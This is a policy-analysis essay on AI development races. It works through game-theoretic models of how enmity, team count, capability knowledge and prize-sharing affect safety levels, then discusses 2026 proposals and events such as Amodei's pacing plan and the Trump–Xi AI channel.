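In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also takes a slightly bigger risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

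s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

(If the answer is above 1, the team takes every precaution.) Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases, and rises with μ because cutting corners helps less when ability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

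| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does having fewer teams in all these cases. More knowledge can raise or lower it. Ignorance is safest, but governments can hardly choose it. If teams already know their own strength and the enmity between them isn't too high, revealing that strength makes them safer. But with maximum enmity and μ at 2, two teams that reveal their strength raise the risk from 33% to 42%.

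Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by merging into joint projects, building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. A pool can lower it by giving the loser some of the benefits of the winner's AI, or by making the loser less afraid of that AI. A full merger also leaves fewer teams.

Sharing discoveries without merging the teams can reduce safety, because it can shrink the leading team's lead as well as the enmity between teams. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If sharing halves the enmity without changing the lead, the team chooses 0.6. But if sharing also cuts the lead to 0.1, the team chooses only 0.2. A joint laboratory that replaced both teams would have no runner-up close behind.

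### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for two countries, A and B. B is careful, and its system has a 95% chance of being safe. A can race, which gives it a 70% chance of winning and its system an 80% chance of being safe, or hold back, which changes those chances to 50% and 95%.

Racing: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 × (1 − e) = 0.845 − 0.285e

Restraint: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − e) = 0.95 − 0.475e

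Racing is worthwhile for A when e is above about 0.55. It raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 15.5%, but A accepts this because it minds losing so much.

If a treaty divides the prize so that the loser gets a share d and the winner keeps the rest, racing is worth 0.56 × (1 − d) + 0.285 × d to A, while restraint is worth 0.475 whatever the share. Racing is therefore worth less than restraint once d exceeds about 31%. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that A races only if losing safely is worth less than about 45% of winning safely.

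The loser's share has to be larger to deter A from racing if B is already racing. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, with a safety of 0.80. If A holds back while B races, A has only a 30% chance. A therefore does better by racing unless its share as loser exceeds about 42%. A share of 35% would keep two careful countries from starting a race, but would not stop a race that had already begun.

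The effect of a share also depends on what the treaty divides. Suppose A's enmity, e, is 0.9, of which 0.3 is about lost business and 0.6 is about being open to attack. Even if B shared enough of the profits to remove the first part, e would still be 0.6, and A would race. This is a problem for worldwide shareholding, which mostly offers rivals money. Grieco's point about relative gains also applies to such shares.

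### Secret programmes and outsiders

The treaty works only if the winner pays up. Suppose A and B agree to split the prize equally, but A secretly races and would keep everything if it won. It can still claim half if B wins:

0.7 × 0.80 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

Holding back is worth 0.475 to A, so A gains about 0.23 by cheating. With no treaty and an enmity of 1, A would gain only 0.085 by racing. A sharing agreement can therefore make a secret programme more tempting than an open race would be without one, because a cheater that loses still gets a share of the result.

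If inspectors who find the programme merely close it, A ends up with the 0.475 it would have had anyway, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. If A would forfeit its whole share, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Baruch's insistence on penalties fixed in advance makes sense for the same reason. A ban on outside work would also help.

An outsider can restart the race even if both partners are honest. Suppose A and B merge their projects, and the joint project faces country C with the same odds as before. If their enmity towards C is 0.8, racing is worth 0.617 to the project and restraint 0.57. Splitting either figure equally between A and B does not change which is larger, so they would race together, with more chips than either had alone.

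### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Racing to the Precipice* models a winner and losers but not the timing of the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time, measured in months. Three laboratories each decide how much of their compute to devote to making their models more capable. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory with a one-year head start has 2.5 times the odds of a given rival.

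Slowing down gives safety research more time. A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

If there are three laboratories (N), the monthly discount rate (r) is 0.25%, the measure of how much a head start helps (κ) is 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's total value (π) is one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because they would count all the hazard their speed creates instead of a third of it, and none could gain on the others by hurrying.

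| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, π halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

The last row is the closest to a shared result. In the basic case, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, or two-thirds of the total. Halving π reduces this to twice as much as each loser, or half the total, and raises each loser's share from a sixth to a quarter. That modest change would lengthen the race by 11 months and cut the chance of catastrophe by a third.

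Removing the prize for speed adds 37 of the 51 months that a common rule would add, and closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe. But that percentage depends on the order of the calculation. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the two figures are 69% and 20%, and their average is 44%.

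These results can't prove that prizes cause racing, because Gan assumed that laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that outcome. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the laboratories would exceed the assumed pace even without a contest, so no contest strength fits. Each laboratory also has to choose one level of research for the whole race, can't vary its safety effort, and doesn't consider income from customers.

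Full publication is the case most relevant to a joint laboratory. If all three published every finding at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its own research added. Bostrom's warning about openness concerned developers who could still pull ahead. Gan expects the race to return to the extent that publication is late or some research stays private, much as a secret programme would revive it between states. The model leaves out the possibility that findings could reach foreign rivals.

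### What carries over to states

Two of Gan's conclusions should apply to governments. The first is that the difference between winning and losing drives the race, so narrowing it should help. The second is that restraint by one side achieves much less than a rule for all. If one laboratory slows to the pace that rule would set, the others slow somewhat too, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%.

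However, a laboratory that comes second still has customers, who may switch to its next model, while a government that comes second may fear that it won't get another chance. If two states thought that the loser would be left with nothing, π would be 1 and, with the other numbers unchanged, the hurdle would be 0.5% + 7.5%, or 8% a month. Two such states would race almost as hard as three laboratories. They also have no government above them that could impose a common rule, as Washington could on American companies.

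Ordinary reciprocity may not help much either. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race with one large prize at the end. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, reckless behaviour spreads when it carries a risk of disaster between 50% and about 83%, even though everyone would be better off being careful. Adding players who are careful only while their opponents are does not change this. Penalties can, but in some conditions they also slow useful work. Rewards that speed up careful teams, such as help with knowledge or staff, worked better in the model. A rival government could offer such help without founding a joint laboratory, but it would be helping a competitor based on inspections it might not trust.

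### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines a pool that excludes China. They expect less racing between Western companies, since no competing companies would remain. The improvement might be small, because teams inside one project can still compete and a government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

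It is much less clear how a central project would affect the race with China. Combining Western compute could enlarge the American lead and leave room for a pause, as MacAskill hopes. But a central project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. It would probably also try harder to steal the model weights, although they would probably be better protected. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they might find it difficult to stop at a dangerous moment, even with a bigger lead.

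Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought guess that centralising would intensify the race with China and is probably a bad idea on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain both guesses are. The first guess fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice* quite well. If the merger widened the American lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from about 0.67 to 0.56.

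### What was on offer in autumn 2026

By September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI laboratories, was asking for a slower race. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

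None of the three steps would give the loser a share of the result. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again combined safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". Such controls may lower China's chance of winning, but they do not make an American win less alarming to China. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a general limit on the pace of development, which would tend to keep the leading companies in front.

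Still, a binding speed limit is the kind of common rule that slows the race in Gan's model, and Amodei included one among his proposals for American legislation in November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, has no such limit. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Gan concludes that the accord could make development somewhat safer but would not slow the race.

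At their September summit in Washington, President Trump and President Xi agreed only to set up channels for communicating about AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. It is unclear whether the two governments met that date. The separate channel for incidents would be well worth having because it could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but each side could still race as fast as it can.

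CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports Trump saying that he would rather not integrate because the United States was leading by a lot. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he had said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi emphasised keeping AI under human control, a shared aim that does not involve joint ownership of AI.

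Chinese suspicion of a coordinated slowdown is also easy to find. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese official who believed this would see the proposed pause as part of the race. An offer of shares or computing power might persuade such an official more than further assurances would, but nobody in Washington was making one.

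In an October 2026 letter, scientists asked for an international body. Such a body could own a laboratory, license laboratories run by others, or publish reports. Only owning a laboratory would give a country that lost the race a share in the result.

### How to tell whether a share changes behaviour

The best evidence would be a government that could have gained by racing but held back because of its share. Researchers could look for this in budgets. Suppose two similar countries each spend $10 billion a year on national frontier models, and one joins a pool. If the member later spends $6 billion and the other $9 billion, the pool may account for about $3 billion of the member's $4 billion cut. Researchers would have to check that the member had not moved the money into a secret military programme.

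A larger share should weaken the incentive to race more than a smaller one. If members with a claim to 40% of the benefits cut their own programmes no more than members with 5%, something other than the share is probably causing the cuts. Pools usually come with rules and inspections, which could explain a slowdown by themselves. Comparing pools with agreements that have similar inspections but no common ownership would help isolate the effect of the share.

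A safety pause would be a harder test. If the joint project stopped for three months to investigate a dangerous model, the member with the best national laboratory would have the most to gain from going ahead alone. If it waited, that would be stronger evidence that a share weakens the incentive to race than if a country with no laboratory waited. Conversely, if a host withheld a partner's share, as France withheld Iran's uranium, and the partner promptly restarted its own programme, the share had probably been holding it back.

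Researchers could test the basic idea before any treaty exists by asking serving officials to play a simulated AI race. The game would use the odds from the worked example and promise the loser a randomly chosen 20%, 35% or 50% of the prize. Officials should race at 20%, hold back at 50%, and at 35% hold back only if they expect the other side to do the same. If they race just as often at 50% as at 20%, something other than the prize is motivating them.
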